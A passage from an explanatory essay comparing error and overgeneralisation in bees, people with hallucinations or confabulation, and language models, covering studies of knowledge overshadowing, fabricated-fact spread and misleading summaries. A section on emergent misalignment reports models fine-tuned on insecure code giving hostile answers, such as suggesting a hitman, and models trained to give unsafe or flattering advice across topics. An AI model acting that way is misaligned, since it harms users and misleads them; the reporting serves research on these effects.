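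Martin-Ordas and Smulders were commenting on an experiment in which Hunt and Chittka looked for the same error in bumblebees. One group of bees first found sugar in artificial flowers with a black-and-white ring, then only in plain blue flowers. A day later, the bees mostly searched the plain blue flowers, but also came to prefer blue rings, which they had never seen, to both black-and-white rings and blue grids.

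Hunt and Chittka's bees seemed to have merged two memories, but Martin-Ordas and Smulders showed that simple associations could produce the same choices. Suppose training makes blue worth 5 points to a bee, a ring 2 points, black-and-white 1 point and a grid 0 points. A blue ring is then worth 7 points, a blue grid 5 and a black-and-white ring 3, so the bee will prefer the blue ring without remembering any such flower.

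Martin-Ordas (2024), in *The constructive nature of memories in insects*, therefore tested bumblebees without training them. Martin-Ordas caught 25 wild bees in plastic tubes and gave each up to four trials. In one trial, a bee drank sugar water from a yellow paper strip for a few seconds and then from a blue paper lollipop. A minute later, it could choose between four objects dipped in plain water:

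- a yellow paper strip, which it had met before
- a yellow lollipop, which combined the colour of one earlier object with the shape of the other
- a blue plastic strip, which shared only its colour with an earlier object
- a purple wooden stick, which was new in both colour and shape.

The first object the bee touched counted as its choice. A second experiment tested 34 bees, in up to two trials each, on objects that had never brought them sugar. The bees first drank from two other objects, then saw an orange paper strip and a blue lollipop that were out of reach. They then chose among the same orange strip, a blue paper strip, a yellow lollipop and a purple pipe cleaner. All four had different colours, so a bee could not do well merely by going to a colour that appeared twice.

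The published statistics and the number of completed trials imply the following choices.

| First object touched | First experiment (97 trials) | Second experiment (67 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The one met before | 50 | 33 |
| The recombined one | 28 | 17 |
| The one with a single old feature | 12 | 14 |
| The entirely new one | 7 | 3 |

The bees chose the right object more often than chance would predict. When they chose wrongly, they picked the recombined object four times as often as the new one in the first experiment, and more than five times as often in the second.

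Simple similarity might explain this. A recombined object has two familiar features and the new one has none, so a bee that generalised by similarity, as pigeons do with colours, would choose the recombined object more often than the new one without falsely remembering it. Martin-Ordas replies that similarity should also have produced two other differences. The bees should have preferred the object with one old feature to the new one, but this difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment. They should also have preferred the recombined object to the one with a single old feature, but that difference was not significant in the second experiment. Martin-Ordas concludes that familiarity alone cannot fully explain the choices, though more evidence is needed to show that bees reconstruct their memories.

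This reply is weakened by the fact that a difference that is not significant may still be real. In both experiments, the numbers fall in the order that similarity predicts. The first of the two nonsignificant differences was 12 choices to 7. Bees with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so there were too few choices to show whether the bees had a preference. The second experiment used the same four objects for every bee, so we cannot rule out that the bees simply disliked purple pipe cleaners.

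The experiments show that bees' wrong choices tend to resemble things they have recently encountered. In the first experiment, a bee may have gone to the yellow lollipop because a yellow strip and a blue lollipop had both held sugar. That would be a sensible induction about where to find sugar and would require no false memory. But such an explanation would not distinguish bees from people, because people's conjunction errors are also usually explained by familiarity.

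### How expectation can turn noise into a signal

Many researchers accept the theory of perception that Barros relies on, in which the brain combines expectation with evidence. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, use the example of a noisy subway station in which you think you hear your name. Bayes' rule for this case can be written with odds:

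odds that someone called = odds before the sound × (probability of the sound if someone called ÷ probability of the sound if nobody did)

Suppose the sound is only noise, and such a sound is four times as likely when nobody has called as when somebody has. The fraction in brackets is then ¼. A listener who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a call would start with odds of 1 to 1 and end with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and would report nothing. A listener who was 90 per cent sure that a friend was about to call would start with odds of 9 to 1 and end with odds of 9 to 4, a probability of 69 per cent. This listener would report hearing the name, even though the sound was evidence against a call.

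A brain might also give expectation or evidence the wrong weight. One simple way to represent this is to raise each part of the rule to a power:

odds that someone called = (odds before the sound)<sup>a</sup> × (the fraction in brackets)<sup>b</sup>

Bayes' rule sets both a and b to 1. The table adds two listeners who do not follow it.

| Listener | Expected chance of a call | a | b | Judged chance of a call | Report |
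|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no particular expectation | 50% | 1 | 1 | 20% | nothing |
| Has good reason to expect a call | 90% | 1 | 1 | 69% | a call |
| Gives expectation too much weight | 75% | 2 | 1 | 69% | a call |
| Gives the sound too little weight | 75% | 1 | ½ | 60% | a call |

Three of these listeners report a call that never came, but for different reasons. If friends really do call on 90 per cent of such occasions, the second listener is doing as well as possible. Reporting a call after this sound will be wrong 31 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for reporting nothing. Some mistakes like this are unavoidable when the evidence is poor and a listener has to rely on past experience. The last two listeners make avoidable mistakes. Anyone who correctly combined an expectation of 75 per cent with the sound would put the chance of a call at 43 per cent and report nothing.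 *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes both kinds of imbalance as possible causes of hearing voices.

A false report does not prove that someone heard anything. Buck and colleagues point out that a person may say "yes" because they would welcome a call, just as a student may guess because a right answer earns a point. Researchers therefore often ask how confident people are, and some look for other signs that people perceived something.

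Weilnhammer, Murai and Whitney (2024), in *Dynamic predictive templates in perception*, found one such sign. They reanalysed an experiment in which 22 healthy people looked for faint, nearly vertical stripes in images of random noise. People were more likely to report stripes when the stripes in the previous image had been clear, which suggests that expectation affected their reports. They were also more likely to report stripes when the noise happened to contain more of a nearly vertical pattern, which a mere habit of saying "yes" would not explain. But since the noise slightly resembled stripes, these errors are closer to what doctors call illusions than to hallucinations.

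Healthy people also varied over time in how they balanced expectation and evidence. For about 29 per cent of the experiment, they relied heavily on what had come before and less on the image in front of them, and they made more false reports during these periods. The switches typically came about two minutes apart.

### People who heard a tone that was not there

Researchers can create an expectation and then watch it produce false perceptions. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) traces the method to Ellson's work in the 1940s. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used it as follows:

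1. They found how loud a tone had to be for each person to just detect it in noise.
2. They played the tone at this level together with a checkerboard pattern, so that people learned to expect the two together.
3. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, they made the tone quieter or left it out more and more often, while still showing the checkerboard.
4. They counted how often people reported a tone when there was none. Powers and colleagues call these reports conditioned hallucinations.

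Of the 59 participants, 15 had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but did not hear voices, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither voices nor illness. All four groups reported tones that were not there. Those who heard voices, whether ill or not, did so more often than the others and were more confident that they had heard a tone. Yet all the groups were about equally good at detecting the tone at the level first set for them.

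Brain scans suggest that people did hear something. Areas that responded to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none. Powers and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to estimate how much weight each person gave to expectation compared with sound. By this estimate, the voice-hearers gave expectation more weight. However, the estimate comes from the same reports of tones, so it is partly another way of describing the result. Overweighted expectations can account for the difference between the groups, but other mechanisms might too.

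This design helps to separate errors of healthy learning from other errors. The checkerboard did go with a tone at first, and then the experimenters changed the pattern, as the farmer did with the turkey. Even people with neither voices nor illness were misled, because they had learned something true that stopped being true. The voice-hearers had the same training, so their additional errors need another explanation. That explanation need not be a disease, because half of the voice-hearers had no diagnosis. But according to the model, participants with a psychotic illness, with or without voices, were slower than the rest to recognise that the link between the picture and the tone had become less reliable.

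### Mice that are confident about an absent sound

In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021) gave mice and people similar tasks. Half of the trials contained a tone hidden in noise, and the others contained only noise. People pressed one of two buttons to report whether they had heard the tone, then moved a slider to show their confidence. Mice answered by poking their noses into one of two openings, then waited for a reward. A mouse that was willing to wait longer was presumably more confident. The researchers call a confident report of an absent sound "hallucination-like".

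None of the people had a psychiatric diagnosis. On a questionnaire, those who made more of these reports also described more hallucinations in everyday life, which suggests that the task measures something relevant to real hallucinations. Schmack and colleagues could also test causes in mice.

| What the researchers did | Confident reports of an absent tone |
|---|---|
| Played the tone more often | Increased |
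| Gave ketamine, an anaesthetic that can cause hallucinations in people | Increased |
| Artificially raised dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain | Increased |
| Gave haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, as well as raising dopamine | Haloperidol reversed the effect of the extra dopamine |

Washington University in St. Louis' *Mice with hallucination-like behaviors reveal insight into psychotic illness* explains that playing the tone more often changed what the mice expected. If tones become more common, a mouse should become more willing to report one after an unclear noise, like the listener who had good reason to expect a call. The resulting mistakes are errors of induction in a healthy, undrugged animal. Ketamine and the extra dopamine, by contrast, caused mistakes by altering the brain, without giving the mouse new evidence about how common tones were.

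The two kinds of error may nevertheless pass through the same circuit. *How dopamine leads to hallucinations* (Bownds, 2021) reprints a summary by Schmack and colleagues, who report that dopamine had often risen naturally just before a mouse made a hallucination-like report. In the tail of the striatum, changes in dopamine resembled changes in how strongly the mouse should expect a tone. Raising dopamine artificially in the same region led to more false reports. The extra dopamine seems to have acted like a stronger expectation of a tone, without any experience to justify it.

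This is the best evidence so far for the expectation account, because the researchers changed the brain directly instead of only observing it. It still leaves some doubt about what the mice perceived. A mouse might wait longer because it expects a reward and not because it has heard a tone. Schmack and colleagues' model separates expecting a tone from expecting a reward, and they found that dopamine in another part of the striatum followed expected reward. But the experiment cannot show whether a mouse has anything like the experience of a person who hears voices. It also shows only that haloperidol counters extra dopamine, not that it would counter ketamine.

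### Hallucinations with different causes

Drugs can cause hallucinations in people through at least three types of receptor, the molecules on nerve cells that respond to chemical signals. *Pharmacology of Hallucinations* (Rolland, Jardri and colleagues, 2014) reviews the evidence.

| Type of drug | Examples | Main action in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychostimulants | cocaine, amphetamine | Increase the effect of dopamine on D2 receptors |
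| Dissociative anaesthetics | phencyclidine (PCP), ketamine | Block NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate |
| Psychedelics | LSD, psilocybin | Stimulate 5-HT2A receptors, which respond to serotonin |

Ketanserin, which blocks serotonin receptors, stopped psilocybin from causing psychosis-like effects, but haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors, did not. Psychedelics usually make people see things, and users often know that what they see is unreal. People with schizophrenia more often hear voices and are less likely to realise that they are not real.

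Hallucinations could still come from expectations that are too strong even if the drugs act on different receptors, because each drug might upset the same balance in a different way. Rolland and colleagues describe a theory like this, in which all three receptors affect a circuit that filters information before it reaches awareness, but they note that it does not easily explain why the experiences differ. Some researchers who see dopamine as the single cause argue that ketamine and PCP also act on D2 receptors. Others reply that these drugs cause hallucinations far more readily than drugs that act only on dopamine.

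Raising dopamine does not always produce false perceptions either. In *Pharmacological Enhancement of Dopamine Neurotransmission Does Not Affect Illusory Pattern Perception* (2024), researchers gave healthy people L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine. They expected them to see more objects in images of pure noise, but found no such effect. This does not contradict the experiments on mice, which concerned hearing and raised dopamine in one small area of the brain.

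A rival theory holds that some hallucinations come from expectations that are too weak. When people speak, the brain predicts the sound of their own voice and responds to it less. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* explains how this kind of prediction could fail for inner speech, so that people who hear voices are mistaking their own words for somebody else's. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* finds evidence both for expectations that are too weak and for ones that are too strong.

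Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that both accounts could be right at different times. People with schizophrenia might rely too little on expectation most of the time, but too much during the periods when everyone depends more on recent experience. The researchers have not yet tested this idea in patients, and until someone does, a theory that allows expectations to be either too weak or too strong could fit almost any result.

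Experiments on expectation differ in what they find unusual about people prone to hallucinations. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) notes that studies with conditioned tones have consistently found that these people rely more on what they learned during the task. Some studies of speech suggest instead that they have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise, whatever the experimenters teach them. If so, this expectation may come from earlier experience.

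Buck and colleagues want theories precise enough for an experiment to rule them out. They propose that any good theory must explain why people prone to hallucinations report more signals, both real and absent, and why they are more confident when they report an absent one. It must also explain why more dopamine in the striatum goes with more severe hallucinations. They note that the strong-expectation theory has clear mathematics but usually lacks a detailed biological mechanism. Its main competitor, which holds that dopamine makes irrelevant events seem important, has the opposite problem. Researchers have also tended to test the two theories with different tasks, so the two are hard to compare. Buck and colleagues think excess dopamine in the striatum is probably enough to cause hallucinations but may not be necessary.

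Hallucinations can also follow damage to the senses. Some people who lose much of their sight see patterns, faces or figures, which is called Charles Bonnet syndrome. The expectation account explains this only in part. A person with little visual evidence has to rely more on expectation, but if the eyes provide no evidence either way, Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, and hardly anyone expects to see an unfamiliar figure at home. A common explanation is that visual areas of the brain become active by themselves when they no longer receive normal signals from the eyes. The person may then interpret this activity in the usual way, although the eyes did not cause it.

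### False memories after brain damage

Anyone can falsely remember a word as having been on a list, but confabulation occurs mostly in patients. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea to Sergei Korsakoff, who described it in people with severe memory loss. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulations from those that cover a gap in memory. Healthy people sometimes produce the gap-covering kind too.

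*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review by McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), suggests that confabulation depends on where the brain is damaged as well as on how much memory is lost. Damage to the hippocampus, deep in the brain's temporal lobes, can leave people unable to form lasting memories of events. After surgeons removed this area from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, he could not learn to recognise the hospital staff who looked after him every day. Patients with this kind of damage can often give facts such as their home address, but not describe a moment from their past in detail.

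McCormick and colleagues connect confabulation instead with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Patients with damage there could describe a single remembered moment in as much detail as healthy people in one study, but in another they had great difficulty describing how a whole event unfolded. Patients with damage to the front of the brain put remembered events at the wrong time more often than patients with damage to the temporal lobes. This supports the theory that Henry, who said he had been married for four months, had put a real memory in the wrong period.

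Healthy and damaged memory may go wrong at a similar step. A person who falsely recalls "sleep" and a patient who confabulates have both accepted something that came to mind without properly checking where it came from. However, the words on the list gave the healthy person some reason to think "sleep" was among them. Henry had plenty of evidence against "four months" from his thirty years of marriage, but he could not use it after his brain damage.

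Experiments on animals can produce false memories that depend even less on experience. Martin-Ordas and Smulders mention rats that treated new objects as familiar after brain damage. They also describe how researchers gave genetically engineered mice and flies artificial memories by activating selected nerve cells. The researchers in such an experiment create part of a mouse's memory themselves, so the mouse has not drawn a wrong conclusion from what it observed.

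## What causes fabrication and overgeneralisation in language models

Researchers can retrain a language model from scratch on sentences they have chosen, which they cannot do with a person. They can also train it for a different purpose or alter its internal activity while it answers. These experiments let them separate causes of error that produce similar behaviour.

### When common facts displace rarer ones

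In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the language model OLMo-7B to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing, because the part of a question with common associations (here, "AI scientists") suppresses the rest ("female").

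The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, so the model may have lacked examples of women. The count must have missed some, because the model also named Fei-Fei Li. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained several models on made-up facts, including rare ones that differed from common ones in only a few words. They calculated a relative hallucination rate by dividing how often a model gave the common answer to a question about a rare fact by how often it gave that answer when it was correct. For example, if those figures were 45 and 90 per cent, the relative hallucination rate would be 50 per cent.

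| Model and type of question | Common facts 10 times as frequent | 25 times | 50 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, dates of events | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, places of events | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Pythia-410M, dates of events | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Pythia-410M, places of events | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

In a second paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the team trained models from scratch on random sequences and fitted three equations to the relative hallucination rate, R:

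R(P) = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>)

R(L) = β log(L/L<sub>c</sub>)

R(S) = γ log(S/S<sub>c</sub>)

P is how many times as often the common fact appears as the rare one. L is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the words that mark it as about the rare fact. S is the size of the model, and the remaining letters are constants. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", which one model completed with "Kim Jong Un", the marking word is "singer", one of seven words, so L is 7. The equations imply that the rate rises by the same amount each time P doubles, and likewise for L and S. If the rate is 20 per cent when P is 10 and 30 per cent when P is 20, it should be 40 per cent when P is 40. The trend must level off eventually, and with random sequences some models had already reached 100 per cent when P was 100.

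The team then tested the law by predicting the rates of models fine-tuned on questions in ordinary English. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. On average, the predictions missed the actual rate by 8.0 per cent of its value, or 4 percentage points when the actual rate was 50 per cent. This is good support for the law, because the constants came from different data. The earlier results in the table fit the law less closely. For questions about places, the doublings from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 100 added 8.4 and 6.6 points for Llama-2-7B, but 9.0 and 17.4 for Pythia-410M.

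The team could not measure P for commercial models, whose training text is secret, but it could vary L. When told that a dead cat is put in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0 per cent chance that the cat would be alive when the box was opened. When the question described the rest of the apparatus at greater length, so that the word "dead" made up a smaller share of the text, GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, the usual answer for a cat that was alive at the start.

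Zhang and colleagues regard overshadowing as overgeneralisation. During training, each example pushes the model's adjustable numbers in some direction, and the more these pushes agree, the better the model tends to generalise. In the 2024 experiments, hallucination increased with this agreement, and also when the researchers strengthened weight decay, a standard technique for improving generalisation by keeping the numbers small.

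However, these are not pure errors of induction. The training data included the rare facts that settled the questions, much as a child who has heard "went" has evidence against "goed". The models had also retained some of this evidence, since a method in the 2025 paper improved their answers without further training. The method finds the words in a question that the model ignored and gives them more influence on the answer. On the test with random sequences, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.8 to 46.8 per cent for a version of Llama-2 and from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent for Mistral-7B.

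The weakest part of the law is the claim that larger models are more prone to overshadowing. In the 2024 experiments with random sequences, the average rate rose only from 77.3 per cent for the smallest Pythia model to 82.1 per cent for one more than 17 times its size. Other researchers have found that size helps with rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, a single formula accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy:

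accuracy = σ(α log<sub>10</sub>(model size) + β log<sub>10</sub>(publications on the topic) + γ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A larger model could therefore partly make up for a topic's rarity.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, suggest that a small model learns something from each rare example, but common examples soon overwrite it. A larger model can learn the common material well enough that further common examples hardly change it, so it keeps what it learned from the rare ones. The researchers confirmed this by adding new tasks to the training text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion adjustable numbers. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

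Both findings could be true. Huang and colleagues worked out their theory in a simplified setting where rare and common tasks share no features, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose rare facts that shared most of their wording with common ones. A large model may remember more rare facts overall and still confuse those that closely resemble a common one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Teaching a model a single false fact can affect its answers to unrelated questions. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), researchers taught a model that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The model then also used the number 79 for how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they have. Ordinary facts and randomly jumbled ones spread much less. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) repeated the experiment with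 1,320 varied texts. The researchers could predict how far a new fact would spread from the probability the model assigned to its key word before training. Two changes to the training reduced the spread by 50 to 95 per cent while still letting the model learn the fact.

Larger sets of examples can change a model's behaviour much more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that it did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested that someone unhappy with her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such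 answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the figure was about 50 per cent. Researchers call this wider change in behaviour emergent misalignment.

The training examples fit at least two patterns, "write insecure code" and "harm the person you are talking to", just as the first four cards fit both "red" and "square". A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this interpretation. They used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for purposes such as teaching. Training on these examples, which fit "do what the user asks", did not produce similar behaviour on other questions. Neither did training on secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause this effect.

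Induction explains why a broad pattern could fit the examples, but not why the model adopted it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that earlier training had given the model an inductive bias towards some generalisations. Betley and colleagues summarise work by other researchers who identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code strengthens. If this feature contributes to many kinds of harmful answer, strengthening it through training on code will affect the other kinds too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of 120 fine-tuned models, Zhao and Wu similarly argue that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, so changing that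 persona through training has broader effects than changing one specific to a single context. Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

Most of these answers are malicious rather than mistaken, but fabrication can spread too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them on subjects outside the training. They measured the change in each kind of bad behaviour by

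Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model hallucinated on 20 per cent of questions before training and 60 per cent afterwards, Δ would be 0.5, because the rate had risen half of the way from 20 to 100 per cent. Averaged over the datasets usable for this test, Δ for hallucination was between 0.20 and 0.73 for six models and almost zero for two. Training on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect on bad behaviour overall. But Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest increase, also did almost 7 percentage points worse on tests of general ability, so some of its new errors may have come from lost knowledge. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

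One of the two unaffected models, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual architecture in which 48 of its 64 layers use a design called Mamba, instead of the transformer's method, to combine information from different words. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model was unaffected because their fine-tuning method, which changes only selected parts of a model, did not change the Mamba components. That seems more likely than Mamba preventing the effects of narrow training from spreading, because Falcon Mamba, which also uses this design, was affected in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026).

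Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on unsafe or excessively flattering answers about one topic and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed roughly the same line for all five:

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate on another topic) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate on the training topic)

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> stretches out rates near 0 and 100 per cent, turning 16 per cent into −1, 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1 and about 98 per cent into 2. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. It was less reliable for predicting the behaviour of a model left out of the calculation, especially for unsafe advice, and one model departed clearly from the line for some pairs of topics. Still, the results suggest that very different architectures can generalise from the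 same examples in much the same way.

But how far unsafe advice spread depended on which layers the researchers trained. The slope β for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose that in both cases the model gives unsafe do-it-yourself advice 16 per cent of the time when half of its medical advice is unsafe. If training raises the medical figure to 98 per cent, the do-it-yourself figure will rise to about 60 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. The training examples are the same, so the additional overgeneralisation in the first case is avoidable. The choice of layers made almost no difference to how far flattery spread.

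### What a model can represent

An architecture can also prevent a model from learning a pattern that its training data make clear. In the trigram example, a model that sees only the two words "out of" has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues derive its minimum error rate from a theorem about multiple-choice questions:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

C is the number of options, and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of this type can achieve when judging whether an answer is right. A trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it must either accept the phrase in both cases or reject it in both. The same is true of "his mind". The model therefore misjudges half of the four combinations, which makes opt ½. With two options, the minimum error rate is 2 × ½ × ½, or 50 per cent.

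A model needs the last eight words to tell the two openings apart. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>32</sup> sequences of eight words, so a program that counted each sequence separately would have no data on most of them. Neural networks avoid this problem by treating similar sequences alike. This removes the trigram model's error but requires more generalisation, which creates other risks, such as treating a question about a rare fact like one about a common fact.

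Architecture also makes letter counting harder, but it does not make the error unavoidable. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters, so to count the Ds it has to have learned how each chunk is spelled. Two other models performed similarly, with answers as high as 7. But R1, which DeepSeek built by further training the base model behind V3, has the same architecture, and it spells the word out and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues add that such questions may be unlike most of the training text.

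Limited capacity can cause fabrication even when a network could represent each pattern separately. *Generalization vs. Hallucination* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with an image network rather than a language model. The network had to reconstruct handwritten digits from light scattered by ground glass, each part of which scattered the light differently. The network could learn about 20 of these scattering patterns at once. In simulations with 40 or more, it drew shapes in the middle of the picture, where digits usually are, that had little to do with the real digit. It had learned what the images had in common but could no longer distinguish them. As with the small transformers that had to memorise random strings, the training data contained the information needed for a correct answer.

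### The goal of predicting text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that many of a language model's errors reflect its training to predict the next word. They predicted that such a model would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the question. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. In one, the models had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" became "png". The same rule decodes any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

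If a message is smudged, it is reasonable to favour a likely sentence, because likelihood is evidence about the missing letters. But when the message is clear and the rule is known, the answer can be deduced, and likelihood should not affect it. The model has therefore misapplied a general expectation about text. This is overgeneralisation, but it is not an unavoidable result of going beyond the evidence.

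In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers. It did much better, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from about 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely, so training for reasoning had reduced the effect without removing it. It also tended to write less reasoning when the answer was likely. GPT-4 and o1 are now far behind the best models, so these figures do not show how accurate current models are.

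The results do not show that predicting one word at a time causes these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. In their analysis, errors arise from fitting a model to the overall distribution of text, and a program that learned to produce whole documents at once would tend to make errors for the same reason. This is compatible with the results on ciphers, because such a program would also learn which sentences are likely.

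### Errors copied from false text

A model can also repeat mistakes in its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. One would expect this if the errors came from the data, since a model that learns its training text better will also reproduce more of the text's mistakes.

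Later training can reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples where it has. These errors differ from guesses about a stranger's birthday because the correct answer is available to teach. The two causes can also combine. If a misconception is much more common in the training text than its correction, the model may give the popular answer even though it has learned the correction, as in overshadowing.

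The model repeated a false fact the researchers had taught it when it said that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, but it went beyond that fact when it used 79 as a running speed. Correcting the fact would remove the cause of both errors, but only the second shows how the model generalises.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the internal cause of some invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They identified features, patterns of activity that correspond roughly to recognisable concepts, and traced how these affect one another. They found that declining to answer seemed to be the model's default:

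1. When a user asks a question, features that lead to a reply such as "I don't know" become active.
2. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features that signal a known name or answer become active too.
3. These suppress the features for declining, and the model answers.
4. If the name is unfamiliar, such as the invented "Michael Batkin", nothing suppresses them, and the model says that it does not know.

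The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the features for known answers, and the model invented a sport for Michael Batkin. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they kept the question the same and changed only the activity inside the model.

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, although the model lacked information about which papers he had written. It then produced a plausible title. However, they traced this mechanism in only one model, and their methods gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

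This error can be an error of induction even though it comes from a particular mechanism. Training seems to have taught the model that it can usually answer questions about people whose names it recognises, and the model applied this real pattern to a case where it does not hold. The people who claimed to recognise invented financial terms made a similar mistake about their own knowledge. Choosing the title is a separate step, and the title could be a guess based on what the model associates with Karpathy and with AI research.

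The two explanations have different implications for prevention. If the cause is that a familiar name suppresses refusal too easily, developers can try to make the suppression depend on whether the model has learned the particular fact. The model still couldn't report what Karpathy wrote, but it could answer "I don't know". Missing knowledge makes a correct answer unlikely, but the mechanism determines whether the model fabricates one, so a learner with the same gap in its knowledge and a better way of detecting it need not make this error.

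### Summaries that claim too much

A model can overgeneralise even when it is given the text it needs. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. For example, a study might report that a treatment was effective in the patients it examined, while the summary says that the treatment is effective. The change from "was" to "is" extends the claim from those patients to patients in general.

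Most of the models overgeneralised even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all of them have since been superseded. Ilievski and colleagues observe that an expert can easily notice when a model replaces a fact with a falsehood. A change of tense is easier to miss, because each sentence may sound like something a scientist would write.

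Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that people had written. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in rates is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If 20 per cent of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give the models a rate of about 55 per cent, less than three times as high. The difference is still large, and it shows that research can be summarised with less overgeneralisation.

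Going from "it worked in this trial" to "it works" is an inductive inference, and its conclusion will sometimes be false. But a model doesn't have to make this inference to summarise a text that already states how far its conclusions extend. The comparison does not show why the models made it so often. They may have learned the style from news reports that leave out the qualifications, or later training may have rewarded answers that sound clear and useful. They may also have replaced the narrower claim in the text with a common phrase such as "the treatment is effective". Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training otherwise identical models on summaries with and without the qualifications, and then varying which summaries they reward.

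## Whether similar errors show a common cause

A child who says "goed" and a language model that names men when asked for female scientists have both carried a pattern too far, and so has a bee that looks for sugar in the wrong flower. The common-cause claim starts from such resemblances. Its supporters reason roughly as follows:

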